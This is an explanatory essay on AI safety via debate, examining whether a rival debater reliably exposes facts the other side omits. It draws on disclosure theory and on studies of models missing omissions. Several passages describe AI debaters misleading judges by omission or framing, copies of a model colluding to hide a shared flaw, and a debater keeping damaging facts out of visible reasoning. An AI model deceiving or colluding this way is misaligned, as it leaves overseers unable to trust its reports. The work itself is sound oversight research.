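# Whether opposing AI debaters reliably expose strategic omissions

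## The debate game and the claim about omissions

AI safety via debate is a proposed method of scalable oversight, the study of how weak overseers can supervise stronger AI systems. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, either a human or a weaker AI model, who picks a winner. A person who reads one answer from a system that knows more than they do may be unable to tell whether it is right. A second system of equal ability, rewarded for winning the argument, has a reason to point out what is wrong with it.

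Supporters of debate often extend this reasoning to omissions. They infer that if one side leaves out an inconvenient fact, the other will supply it, so neither can mislead the judge by omission. The original proposal comes close to this claim but does not make it.

### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
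2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own probability of winning. The game is zero-sum, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to the same total, so whatever helps one debater hurts the other equally.

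The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as that the winner is whoever "said the most useful true thing". Nobody assigns the debaters a side, unlike in a courtroom or in many later experiments in which one debater must argue for the wrong answer.

Debate is mainly a way of training models. The debaters learn by self-play, in which a model competes against copies of itself and adjusts towards whatever wins, much as the strongest Go programs learned Go. Once training is over, developers can stop after the second step and use the answer.

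The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They consider it an empirical question whether this holds in any particular setting, and their evidence in 2018 was a theoretical argument and a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. If the claim holds, they hope the game settles into a Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither debater could do better by changing only its own strategy) where both tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They also suggest instructing judges to punish "misleading behavior revealed as misleading by the other player", even when the verdict then leaves the original question unanswered. Under this rule, the judge punishes misleading behavior only if the opponent exposes it.

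In the running example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree. Alice then says the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater resigns because they no longer expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

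In those four statements, each debater exposed an omission by the other. Bob's answer left out the passport problem, which Alice pointed out. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the proposal, describes this as a flaw "which had not occurred to us". Alice's reply was true but left out the faster service, which Bob pointed out. The judge might have felt sure of Bali after the second statement and sure of Alaska after the third. If the debate had stopped after the third statement, Alice would have won because of her omission.

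Many other facts never come up, including that Bali has nicer beaches and that Hawaii is another option. Irving and colleagues intend this. Good play follows a single line of argument, and a debater who abandons its line for a new one loses. At most, then, debate could ensure that the judge hears whatever would overturn the verdict, not everything relevant.

### What counts as a strategic omission

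A debater commits a strategic omission when they know a fact but leave it out because stating it would move the judge away from their side. Whether an omission is strategic therefore depends on the debater's knowledge and reasons, which a transcript may not show. In the holiday example, it is unclear whether Bob knew about the passport when he proposed Bali. If he knew and kept quiet to win, he committed a strategic omission, but his words would have been the same if he hadn't known.

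An omission also differs from a false statement. The traditional definition of lying in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to someone with the intention that they believe it. On that definition nobody can lie by saying nothing, although it is quite possible to deceive by saying nothing. (Some writers do count deceptive withholding as lying, but theirs is the looser usage.)

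A palter, a true statement that misleads, falls between the two. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives a similar example in another version of the holiday debate. The debater defending Alaska says that it is pleasantly warm in the summer, and the opponent answers that it is January. Mary's answer and the claim about Alaska's summers would both pass a fact-check, because the deception depends on what the speaker left out.

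Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions for language models in *From Hallucination to Scheming*. They separate fabrication, omission and misleading framing, and within each, they distinguish side effects of training from strategic cases. To call a case strategic, they want evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading someone as serving that objective, and chose its output for that reason. In a debate the objective is plain, since training rewards winning, but it is much harder to establish why a debater left out a particular fact.

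A judge also has to allow for harmless brevity, because every short statement leaves something out. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in its rubric for a model that monitors other models for deception. The rubric excuses abbreviated answers, omission of irrelevant details or private information, and open refusals to disclose. The monitor may call an omission deceptive only if there is evidence that the model was trying to give someone a seriously false impression, and it must identify who would be misled and about what. This monitor could read the other model's reasoning as well as its answer, whereas the judge in the 2018 game sees only the debate.

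A strategic omission, as defined above, need not lead to a wrong verdict. Suppose Bali really is the best choice and Bob hides the cost of the flight because he fears it will put the judge off. The judge still reaches the right answer, but without information they should have had.

### From lies to omissions

The central claim of the 2018 proposal is about lies. Read literally, and under the traditional definition of lying, it does not cover omissions. Irving and colleagues come closest to addressing omissions when they hope that being convincing will mean "revealing subtle arguments or counterpoints rather than misleading salesmanship", and when they suggest punishing misleading behaviour after the opponent has revealed it. They never claim that the opponent will state every damaging fact that a debater leaves out.

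The claim about omissions is an inference from the zero-sum payoff. Suppose Alice has left out a fact, and she has a 70% chance of winning if it stays hidden but a 40% chance if Bob states it. Stating it raises Bob's chance from 30% to 60%, a gain equal to Alice's 30-point loss. Bob therefore has as strong a motive to state the fact as Alice has to hide it, but a motive doesn't guarantee that he will state it.

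The theoretical argument in the proposal shows what else Bob needs. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a fixed procedure *H* that reads a question *q*, a statement *x* from Alice and a reply *y* from Bob, and returns 1 if Alice wins. Alice can guarantee a win exactly when

∃*x* ∀*y* : *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

that is, when some statement of hers survives every reply that Bob could make. If she has left out a fact that would turn *H* against her, then some reply *y* contains that fact, and *x* was not a winning statement after all. In this idealised game the claim about omissions is simply true.

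The claim about omissions is true because of what the formula assumes. "Every reply" includes replies a real Bob would never think of, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that their model gives the debaters unlimited computing power. The missing fact has to fit into *y*, and the judge has to respond to it correctly. The model's judges are limited but make no errors. The formula doesn't require *y* to be true, so Bob could also win with an invented fact that fools *H*. The proposal therefore still needs its separate claim that lies are easy to refute.

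With real debaters and real judges, then, the inference from zero-sum payoffs to exposed omissions depends on four conditions:

- The opponent gains by raising the missing fact.
- The opponent knows the fact and notices that it is missing.
- The opponent has room to state it, within both the turn budget (the number of statements each debater may make) and the word limit (the greatest length allowed for one statement).
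- The judge believes the opponent.

The zero-sum payoff establishes only that the opponent would gain from exposing an omission, and only if the omitted fact affects who wins. A fact that doesn't affect who wins may still matter a great deal to the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes this point with a mathematical model of debate. Many different sets of true claims can support the same correct verdict, so a debater can choose, frame and order its claims to pursue another aim without giving up its chance of winning.

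The proposal relies mainly on self-play to address the problem of knowledge. Two copies of one model should know roughly the same things, whereas Irving and colleagues warn that a debater much stronger than its opponent may tell lies the opponent cannot refute. They also consider letting each debater read the other's activations from earlier turns, which are the intermediate values a neural network computes. This would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". It might do the same for intentional omissions, though they do not say so.

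Exposure means that the opponent states the omitted fact in the debate, and credited exposure means that the judge also changes its belief accordingly. In experiments at OpenAI in late 2019, described in *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found that exposure can occur without being credited when people debate physics problems. Dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in a misleading way, then made individually true claims that led, within that framework, to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they could only attack this framework than when they were building their own case.

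Barnes and colleagues' rules also make a missed omission more harmful. When a debate ends early because no objection remains in dispute, the judge is supposed to assume that the unchallenged claims face no obvious objection that the judge would have accepted. This is reasonable if opponents are thorough, but when an opponent overlooks something, the judge treats the lack of an objection as a reason to trust the claims.

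### Consultancy and hidden texts

To test whether an opponent makes any difference, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy for this purpose in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge may ask questions, but nobody argues back. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge.

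However, consultancy differs from debate in two ways: the judge hears only one case, and nobody rebuts it. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) added double consultancy to separate these differences. The judge reads arguments for both answers side by side, but neither side has seen the other's. A missing fact can still surface if it is part of the other side's case, but neither side can rebut the other. Any advantage debate has over double consultancy should therefore come from the debaters' ability to answer each other. A second one-sided case may add very little alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, in preliminary runs on programming problems, double consultancy was not detectably better than single consultancy with a larger judge and was significantly worse with a smaller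 one.

Many of these experiments use hidden-text debate, in which the debaters can read a text and the judge sees only what they quote from it. The idea goes back to Irving and colleagues, who proposed debaters that know more than the judge as a substitute for debaters that reason better than people, which they could not yet build. Michael and colleagues used science fiction stories averaging 27,700 characters, whose contents a judge could hardly guess from general knowledge. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 of certified quotation, so the two debaters together could reveal at most about 1.8% of the story per round.

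This design suits the study of omissions unusually well. Shi and colleagues found that only 18% of the 50 deception benchmarks they surveyed test for omission, which they say is difficult because it requires specifying what the model should have said. Here, the experimenter can look that up in the hidden text.

In the study by Michael and colleagues, which used human debaters, judges reached the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 52% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, which Michael and colleagues attribute to the lack of an opponent who would expose the omission. But in 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, an honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed, despite having the full story and an incentive to quote it. These percentages are rough because each is based on only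 about 25 wrong verdicts, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a motivated opponent who has access to a fact will reliably state it.

Hiding texts from the judge also makes the judge's task easier in one respect. The judge lacks information but can still reason normally, and would understand the decisive passage at once if someone quoted it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) identifies simulating the capability gap between humans and superhuman AI as the core difficulty of such studies. A judge facing that gap might read the missing fact and not see why it matters.

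## When the opponent gains by raising the missing fact

### What a fact is worth to each debater

Call the debaters A and B, and let *p* be the judge's belief in A's answer at the end of the debate. A receives *p* and B receives 1 − *p*. (If the judge picks a single winner, *p* can stand for A's chance of winning.) Suppose A has left out a fact. The debate ends at *p* if the fact stays hidden and at *p*′ if someone states it. Stating it changes A's payoff by *p*′ − *p* and B's payoff by

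(1 − *p*′) − (1 − *p*) = *p* − *p*′.

The two changes add up to zero, so any fact that moves the judge gives exactly one debater a reason to state it.

Both beliefs are the judge's beliefs after all the replies. In the holiday debate, the passport problem ruled out Bali only until Bob mentioned the expedited service. If the judge then returned to their earlier belief, Alice gained nothing by raising the problem, however damaging it looked at first. A debater who expects a good reply to a fact therefore has little reason to raise it.

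The opponent's incentive matters most when a fact helps on one point but exposes a weakness on another. Suppose the judge's belief in Alaska is 0.70, and Bob, who is arguing for Bali, has read a travel bulletin. It reports that the road to the Alaskan lodge often closes, which on its own would lower the judge's belief to 0.55, but it also warns of volcanic ash near Bali's airport. If Bob cites the bulletin, Alice will quote the ash warning and the judge's belief will end at 0.72, so Bob doesn't mention it.

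As derived above, Alice gains 0.02 if the whole bulletin comes out, so she now has an incentive to raise it. The incentive is weak, and she will prefer any argument that gains her more. The judge may hear about neither the road nor the ash, although each is a good reason to reconsider the trip. The payoffs depend only on the balance between the two answers, so neither debater gains much by stating a fact that damages both about equally.

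### The cost of a turn

A debater with a limited number of statements gives up one argument to make another. Suppose again that the judge's belief in A is 0.70, and that B has one turn left. The missing fact would lower that belief to 0.55, and B's best other argument would lower it to 0.50.

| What B does with the turn | Judge's belief in A | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Adds nothing | 0.70 | 0.30 |
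| States the missing fact | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Makes the best other argument | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B rationally leaves the fact out. Stating it would gain B 0.15 compared with adding nothing, which is 0.05 less than the 0.20 B could gain by making a different statement. With one turn, B states the missing fact only if no other statement would lower the judge's belief further. With several turns, B states it only if it belongs to the set of statements that together leave *p* lowest.

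A's omission succeeded even though B knew the fact and would have gained by stating it. If the fact and the other argument are independent evidence, a judge who heard both would end at about 0.34, not 0.50. Only A's omission was strategic, because B left the fact out for lack of room, but the judge is missing the same information either way.

B leaves out the missing fact only when another argument would sway the judge more, so B will probably raise a fact that would settle the debate unless it has something even more persuasive to say. However, that other argument could be misleading, and if the judge finds it compelling enough, B will choose it over the missing fact just as it would a sound argument.

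The rules of the 2018 game can also make further facts redundant. Irving and colleagues want refuting one of the opponent's arguments to be enough, even if the opponent gave several. They need this rule to keep debates short. But once B has made one successful objection, B gains nothing by listing A's other omissions.

### What a judge can infer from silence

A judge could compensate for B's silence by being suspicious of A's silence. Economists have studied this in disclosure theory, which concerns people who can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it.

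Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and earns more the more of it a buyer chooses to buy. The salesman may conceal any of the data but cannot misreport them. Milgrom proved that the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase in every sequential equilibrium, which here means that each side acts in its own interest and the buyer interprets each report in light of the salesman's strategy. The buyer assumes the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman never gains by hiding it. Milgrom credits Grossman with essentially the same argument, published in 1981 in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

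The proof assumes that the salesman cannot lie, that reporting is free, and that the buyer can detect any withholding. In effect, the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which a debate judge usually can't do.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only *k* of the salesman's *N* pieces of data. In one equilibrium of this version, the salesman reports the *k* most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the worst one reported. For example, if a salesman with ten test scores can show only three and shows a 9 and two 8s, the buyer concludes that the other seven scores are 8 or lower. The buyer thinks less of the product but doesn't learn whether the missing scores are 7s or 1s. Short statements put a debate judge in much the same position, because the judge knows that the debater has left things out but not what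 they are.

The judge may also be unable to tell whether a debater is hiding a fact or doesn't know it. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, follow earlier work in allowing for informants who have no evidence to disclose. Their formula for what to believe after silence averages over the innocent and guilty explanations. Suppose a judge starts at 0.50 and thinks there is an 80% chance that A has seen a test result. A good result would move the judge to 0.70 and a bad one to 0.30, and the two are equally likely. A shows a good result and hides a bad one. After silence, the judge should believe

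(0.2 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.30) / (0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.37.

Silence counts against A, but less than showing the bad result would, since that would leave the judge's estimate at 0.30. If the judge thinks there is only a 20% chance that A has seen a result, silence leaves the estimate at 0.48, and A loses almost nothing. So even a judge who reasons perfectly cannot stop A from gaining by an omission.

Real people reason less well than this. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or stay silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

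In theory, almost every sender should reveal their number. A sender with a 5 shows it, so a receiver who sees nothing should conclude that the number is at most 4. A sender with a 4 then gains by showing it too, so silence implies at most 3. The same reasoning repeats until only senders with a 1 have nothing to gain by revealing their number.

In the experiment, senders disclosed favourable numbers but withheld less favourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence. On average, senders correctly anticipated how receivers would guess, so they had good reason to withhold. Repeated feedback made receivers more sceptical, but a debate judge who can't check the answer will rarely find out afterwards what a debater withheld. The game was also far simpler than a debate, since receivers knew that the sender had exactly one number and what it could be.

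### Opposed parties and a naive judge

An opponent may be able to compensate for a judge who is not sceptical enough. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined whether competition between interested parties brings all the relevant information to a decision maker. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competition, and that competition is generally not enough for one who is unsophisticated or poorly informed. The exception most relevant to debate is when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, in which case competition reduces the decision maker's need for both sophistication and prior knowledge.

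According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, full disclosure occurs in this model because, whatever the true state of affairs, at least one party wants the decision maker to know it. A judge then doesn't have to interpret silence, because whoever gains from a fact states it. That would protect even a naive judge who considers only what the debaters say, such as the judge in feature debate, a mathematical model in which each argument truthfully reveals one fact.

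This result is the closest disclosure theory comes to the claim about omissions. A debate between two answers meets the condition for every fact that moves *p*, but the result also depends on assumptions that a debate may not satisfy. It assumes that the parties supply verifiable information, so they cannot invent evidence. Kartik and colleagues list Milgrom and Roberts's paper among those that assume all informed parties have the same information. The result also assumes that parties give up nothing by disclosing a fact, whereas a debater has to use a turn to do so.

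Kartik and colleagues show that when disclosure is costly, adding an informant can harm the decision maker. In their main model, each informant receives separate evidence or none, cannot lie, and incurs a fixed cost to disclose. Because of this cost, informants withhold some mildly favourable evidence, even though silence leaves the decision maker with a worse impression than the evidence would. When a second informant joins, the first expects the second's message to correct some of that impression on average. The first therefore has less reason to disclose and withholds more. The same reasoning applies when the two have opposite interests.

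In one of their examples, a single informant discloses either of two favourable signals, while two opposed informants each disclose only their most favourable one. The decision maker's score is minus the squared error of their estimate, so closer to zero is better. The average score is −0.1864 with one informant and −0.19 with two. The difference is tiny, and the example uses a high disclosure cost of 0.36, on a scale where moving the decision maker from certainty in one answer to certainty in the other is worth 1. A fixed disclosure cost also differs from what a debater gives up by using a turn, which depends on what else it could say. Still, the example refutes the claim that adding an opponent always leaves the judge better informed.

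Free disclosure doesn't remove the problem entirely. Kartik and colleagues also consider a case where each opposed informant sees either the same piece of evidence or nothing. In this case, each informant discloses strictly less than it would alone. When both are silent, the decision maker cannot tell which of them might be hiding something, so each one's silence looks less suspicious. Some decision makers would do better with either informant alone than with both.

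Penalties for concealment have the opposite effect. In the main model, when the penalty for hiding evidence is larger than the penalty for disclosing it, each informant discloses more when the other does, and the decision maker is always better off with both informants. This lends some support to Irving and colleagues' suggestion that judges punish misleading behaviour. But the informants in the model are penalised whenever they conceal evidence, whereas a debater is penalised only if the opponent exposes the concealment, so A escapes the penalty when B uses the last turn for a better argument instead.

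Other work on opposed parties allows them to distort evidence as well as withhold it. *Efficient Communication in Organizations* (2022) compares ways for an organisation to consult people who can spend resources on fabricating data, and it supports something close to the debate format. Consulting people with opposed interests in public and in sequence is the only arrangement that is efficient, minimal and robust to collusion. The experimental evidence is less favourable. *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets*, by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, compared one sender with two equally informed senders who had conflicting interests and could misreport at a cost. The senders conveyed less information than they would in the most informative equilibria.

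### Facts that neither side gains by raising

In the examples so far, at least one debater would gain from disclosing the missing fact if disclosing it had no downside. Sometimes neither debater would gain, and then giving them more turns doesn't help.

An omission can go unexposed when both debaters defend the same wrong answer, which the 2018 rules allow. If Alice and Bob both recommend Bali and know that its airport is closed, neither can use that fact against the other without damaging their own answer. Irving and colleagues expect competition to prevent this, because if Alice gives a poor answer, Bob can win by giving a better one. But Bob will do so only if he thinks he can persuade the judge, and Irving and colleagues worry that people may cling to false beliefs. If both debaters expect this of the judge, they may both choose the popular wrong answer, and then neither has a reason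 to mention its flaws.

Debaters who defend different answers can have the same problem if a third answer is correct. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.42 to Alaska, 0.28 to Bali and 0.30 to some other destination being best. If the judge must choose between Alaska and Bali, what matters is Alaska's share of the probability assigned to those two:

0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 0.60.

Now suppose a fact would raise Hawaii's probability to 0.90, leaving 0.06 for Alaska and 0.04 for Bali. Alaska's share of the probability left for Alaska and Bali is still 0.60, so neither debater would gain by stating the fact, even though it would convince the judge that both are probably wrong.

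Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits used a scoring rule of this kind. Two debaters each claimed that a hidden image showed a particular digit, then revealed pixels to a trained classifier that acted as the judge. In the version where both debaters committed to their digits in advance, the debater whose digit the classifier scored higher won, and the classifier's scores for the other eight digits didn't count. This caused no difficulty because one debater always named the correct digit. The same holds for any test in which the experimenter supplies one right answer and one wrong one, so good results in such a test provide little evidence about cases where both answers are wrong.

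In the original game, a debater can propose Hawaii as an opening answer, but Irving and colleagues want debaters to lose if they switch to it later. As a partial remedy for questions the debaters cannot settle, they propose that the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. A similar reward for showing that both answers are wrong would give one debater a reason to mention Hawaii, provided the other debater still loses.

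The incentive can also disappear when the payoffs are not zero-sum. In the earlier example, the missing fact lowers the judge's belief in A from 0.70 to 0.55. Suppose B has no better argument, and both debaters receive a bonus of 0.20 if the debate ends without triggering a safety review. If raising the fact would trigger a review, B would gain 0.15 from the judge but lose the 0.20 bonus, while A would lose 0.35 in total. Both debaters therefore prefer silence, even though the judge still scores them against each other.

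Debaters can have a shared bonus that isn't explicitly part of the scoring. For example, two copies of a model might share the goal of not revealing a flaw they have in common. Irving and colleagues argue that letting debaters remember earlier debates would not change optimal play, because the game is zero-sum. That argument doesn't apply to debaters with a common interest, who might each gain over many debates by staying quiet about the other's omissions. So to check whether the opponent gains by exposing an omission, a developer has to consider all of the debaters' goals, including unintended ones.

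Finally, a fact may matter to the judge without affecting who wins. If the judge chooses the answer they consider more likely, and the debaters care only about that choice, B gains nothing by lowering the judge's belief in A from 0.70 to 0.55, because A still wins. Rewarding the debaters according to the judge's final belief would give B a reason to raise the fact. It wouldn't help with facts that leave that belief unchanged, such as the price of a restaurant that the judge will visit whichever destination they choose.

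A correct verdict doesn't determine what else the judge believes, so Holland and colleagues conclude that evaluators should examine the information a debate conveys as well as its verdict. A developer who wants debaters to have a reason to supply a particular piece of information has to make some verdict depend on it, for instance by holding a separate debate about what the trip will cost.

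## Whether the opponent knows the fact and notices that it is missing

A debater who would gain by stating an omitted fact must also know the fact and notice that it is missing. Irving and colleagues assume both, writing that once training has settled, "both agents are assumed to be using the best arguments available". In a footnote, they acknowledge that limited model capacity can make a game with no hidden information play like one with hidden information.

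### Equal knowledge and how debaters lose it

Self-play is meant to ensure that B knows whatever A knows, since both run on the same weights (the numbers that store what a model learned in training). Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) relied on this reasoning in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained one model both to answer questions and to criticise answers, and expected the critic to know about any mistake the answerer knew about.

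Two copies of a model can learn different things once they start working separately. Suppose two copies, A and B, debate whether a program is ready for release. A wrote the program and ran 40 tests on it, 3 of which failed. A truthfully tells the judge that the program passed its login, payment and search tests, but doesn't mention the failures. B never saw the results, so it may suspect a failure but can't name one.

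Irving and colleagues discuss a similar problem with questions too large to show the judge in full. The debaters reveal parts of the material instead, which works only if they can't fake what they reveal. They point out that debating the result of a coin flip is useless if the coin stays hidden. For private tool results, the obvious remedy is to give B the complete log or let B rerun the tests. Without either, the transcript will probably show A citing results that B never quotes, and B asking for them or voicing a general doubt before moving on.

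When the debaters read different documents, B may not even have a suspicion. If each does its own web search, A may find a product recall that B's search missed. B then has no reason to ask about it, and the debate reads exactly like a debate about a product with no recall. Only the search logs would reveal the problem, by showing that A opened the recall notice and B didn't. (Some courtroom-style experiments vary on purpose which side holds which facts.)

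Hidden reasoning can also leave B unaware of an objection that A has found. Many models write private reasoning before they answer, and A may identify the best objection to its own case there and deliberately omit it from its public statement. B sees only that statement, so it must find the objection independently. It may fail to, because models generate text partly at random and two copies given the same material can reason differently. A developer who keeps both sets of reasoning can look for an objection that appears in A's but not in B's. If it appears in both, B knew the fact and chose another argument, so the problem is B's incentives or a lack of space.

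The 2018 suggestion of sharing activations partly addresses this problem. If B could read A's internal state from earlier turns, B might recover the objection, and perhaps the failed tests and the recall notice, because A's network processed all of them. B would still have to interpret the activations and pick out the one relevant item. Showing B the text of A's reasoning is simpler, but it gives A a reason to keep damaging information out of that text, since B would use it to win.

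Developers can also give debaters unequal knowledge by pairing models that differ in size, training or time to think. The weaker model misses facts that the stronger one leaves out. A single transcript can't establish that the models are unequal, because the omitted fact may have been obscure. It is better to have the two models swap sides over many debates. If the same model keeps missing omissions whichever answer it defends, the models are unevenly matched. Even an evenly matched critic adds little if it is no better than the judge at finding flaws.

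### Why an absence is harder to notice than an error

Even when B knows the fact, nothing in A's statement reminds B of it. B can check what A said for errors, but to notice an omission, B has to think of what A could have said and compare that with what A did say.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this difference precise in *Judging Is Not Enumerating* by imagining a reviewer who can tell perfectly whether any candidate belongs on a list of acceptable answers. The reviewer can find every wrong entry by going down the list once, but has to think of a missing entry in order to find it. A reviewer, human or machine, who can check only some of the candidates outside the list and doesn't know how long the list should be can never certify that it is complete.

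Chen and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean reviewers can't notice omissions, and a debater has an easier task than their reviewer. B only needs to find one missing fact that changes the judge's mind, not certify that A's case is complete, and B knows that the fact must count against A's case.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models notice omissions in about the easiest setting possible. The researchers gave each model an original document and a copy with roughly a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, then asked it to list what was missing. The 4,302 tasks used poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. Answers were scored by F1, which combines the share of missing items that a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct, so a model can't score well by reciting the whole original.

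| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes | Average F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

A simple program that compared the two documents line by line would solve these tasks. The models did far better when Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines. The three models they tested this way scored about 99.5% on the poems and at least 86.2% on the code.

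AbsenceBench suggests that models miss omissions because of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each piece of text to other pieces. A model can attend to an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves nothing at that position to attend to. The paper tested this explanation by putting the words "missing line" at each gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score without reasoning rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and GPT-4.1-mini's rose from 35.5% to 52.1%. The result fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show where to look and how many lines are missing. B can't use this remedy in a debate, because B would have to find the omission in A's case before marking it.

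Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, at least for poems and number sequences. That is a bad sign for debate, where A may leave out only one fact.

These scores are old for late 2026. The website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* lists only the original 14 models, and newer ones may well do much better. But even a perfect score would prove little about debate, because the task gives the model the complete original and tests only literal deletions. Fu and colleagues make the same point about future models that solve their benchmark.

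### What reviewers miss when nobody marks the gap

Two studies from 2026 test reviewing models on omissions more like those in a debate. Chen and colleagues took lists of words with a given meaning, added two wrong words or removed two correct ones, and asked models to repair the lists. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, caught 86% of the wrong words but restored only 15% of the missing ones. The 72-billion-parameter version restored 37.5%, but it also proposed an average of more than five unsupported additions to each list that needed no repair.

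They also tested a newer model, GPT-5.1, on an easier version. It could see all 15 candidate words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter", that determined which ones belonged on the list. GPT-5.1 found 64% of the omissions, but it also proposed additions to 54% of the complete lists. The difference of about 9 points is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The corresponding difference for wrong entries was about 30 points.

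In a debate, an opponent that over-reports in this way would allege omissions whether or not A has left anything out. Such an opponent will sometimes expose a real omission, but the judge has little reason to believe its allegations. A developer can check for this by including debates in which A's case omits nothing important.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied models that check AI-drafted medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They removed, added or altered one fact in accurate notes, then tested whether a checking model rated the accurate note above the flawed one. Guessing would be right half the time. Across eight designs, the checkers were right for 79–94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, and for 50–63% when one had been removed.

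Asking the checkers to look for missing information as well as errors made them flag more of the notes with omissions, but also more of the accurate ones. Breaking the task into steps worked better. One model listed the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another then looked for each fact in the note. This procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the accurate ones. A single model that was prompted to work the same way and given time to reason flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both results are large improvements on the eight earlier designs, the best of which, at a tolerable rate of false alarms, flagged 8.3% and 6.5%. The single model still missed nearly two-thirds of the notes with omissions.

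Trained debaters may not miss omissions at the same rate, because none of these checkers earned a reward for winning, and the eight basic designs had no time to reason. In another of the tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was much better at judging single words against a rule than at listing all the words that satisfied it, but the gap almost vanished when the model could reason first. When the task was writing software tests, where no short rule settles what to include, reasoning narrowed the gap for one leading model and didn't help another. Finding omissions in an argument is more like writing software tests, since no rule lists everything that a fair case for Bali should mention.

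The results suggest an easy change to a debate set-up. B can list the facts that bear on the question before reading A's statement, then check the statement against the list. But when a fact was still mentioned in passing elsewhere in the medical note, neither of the better methods reliably caught its removal from the place where it mattered. A debater might exploit this by mentioning an awkward fact once, in an unimportant place, and leaving it out of the argument it would damage.

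If B knows a fact but doesn't notice that it is missing, B will tend to dispute A's claims one by one without bringing up subjects that A hasn't raised. The developer can then ask B about the missing fact directly, outside the debate. A correct answer means that B knew the fact and failed to use it.

Human debaters may not have quite the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted patient messages in which doctors caught omissions about as often as errors. But they caught only a quarter to a third of each, and the task was not debate.

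### Recognising a flaw without being able to state it

A debater may also realise that something is wrong with A's answer but be unable to say what. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found early evidence of this in 2022. Their model wrote short summaries of particular aspects of a text, then criticised them. Some of its criticisms were about omissions. For example, its critique of a summary that described a story's setting as a medieval kingdom was that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. The researchers also had people write deliberately misleading summaries, and reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it.

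The researchers then compared the model's ability to recognise flaws with its ability to explain them. The model wrote two summaries of the same text, and the researchers chose between them in two ways. One used the model's own estimate of whether each summary had a flaw. The other used people's ratings of how serious and valid the model's critiques of each summary were. The model's estimates selected better summaries than its critiques did, and the gap didn't shrink in larger models. Saunders and colleagues concluded that models may have relevant knowledge that they "cannot or do not articulate as critiques".

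They also point out that the model may instead have recognised the style of a careless writer, without knowing of any particular flaw. On two other tasks, addition and reading comprehension, the critiques did better than the estimates, so the gap isn't universal. The models also date from 2022 and were trained to imitate human critiques, not to win debates. The distinction still matters, because in a transcript, a debater B who had only an estimate would repeatedly call A's answer incomplete or misleading without naming anything the judge could check.

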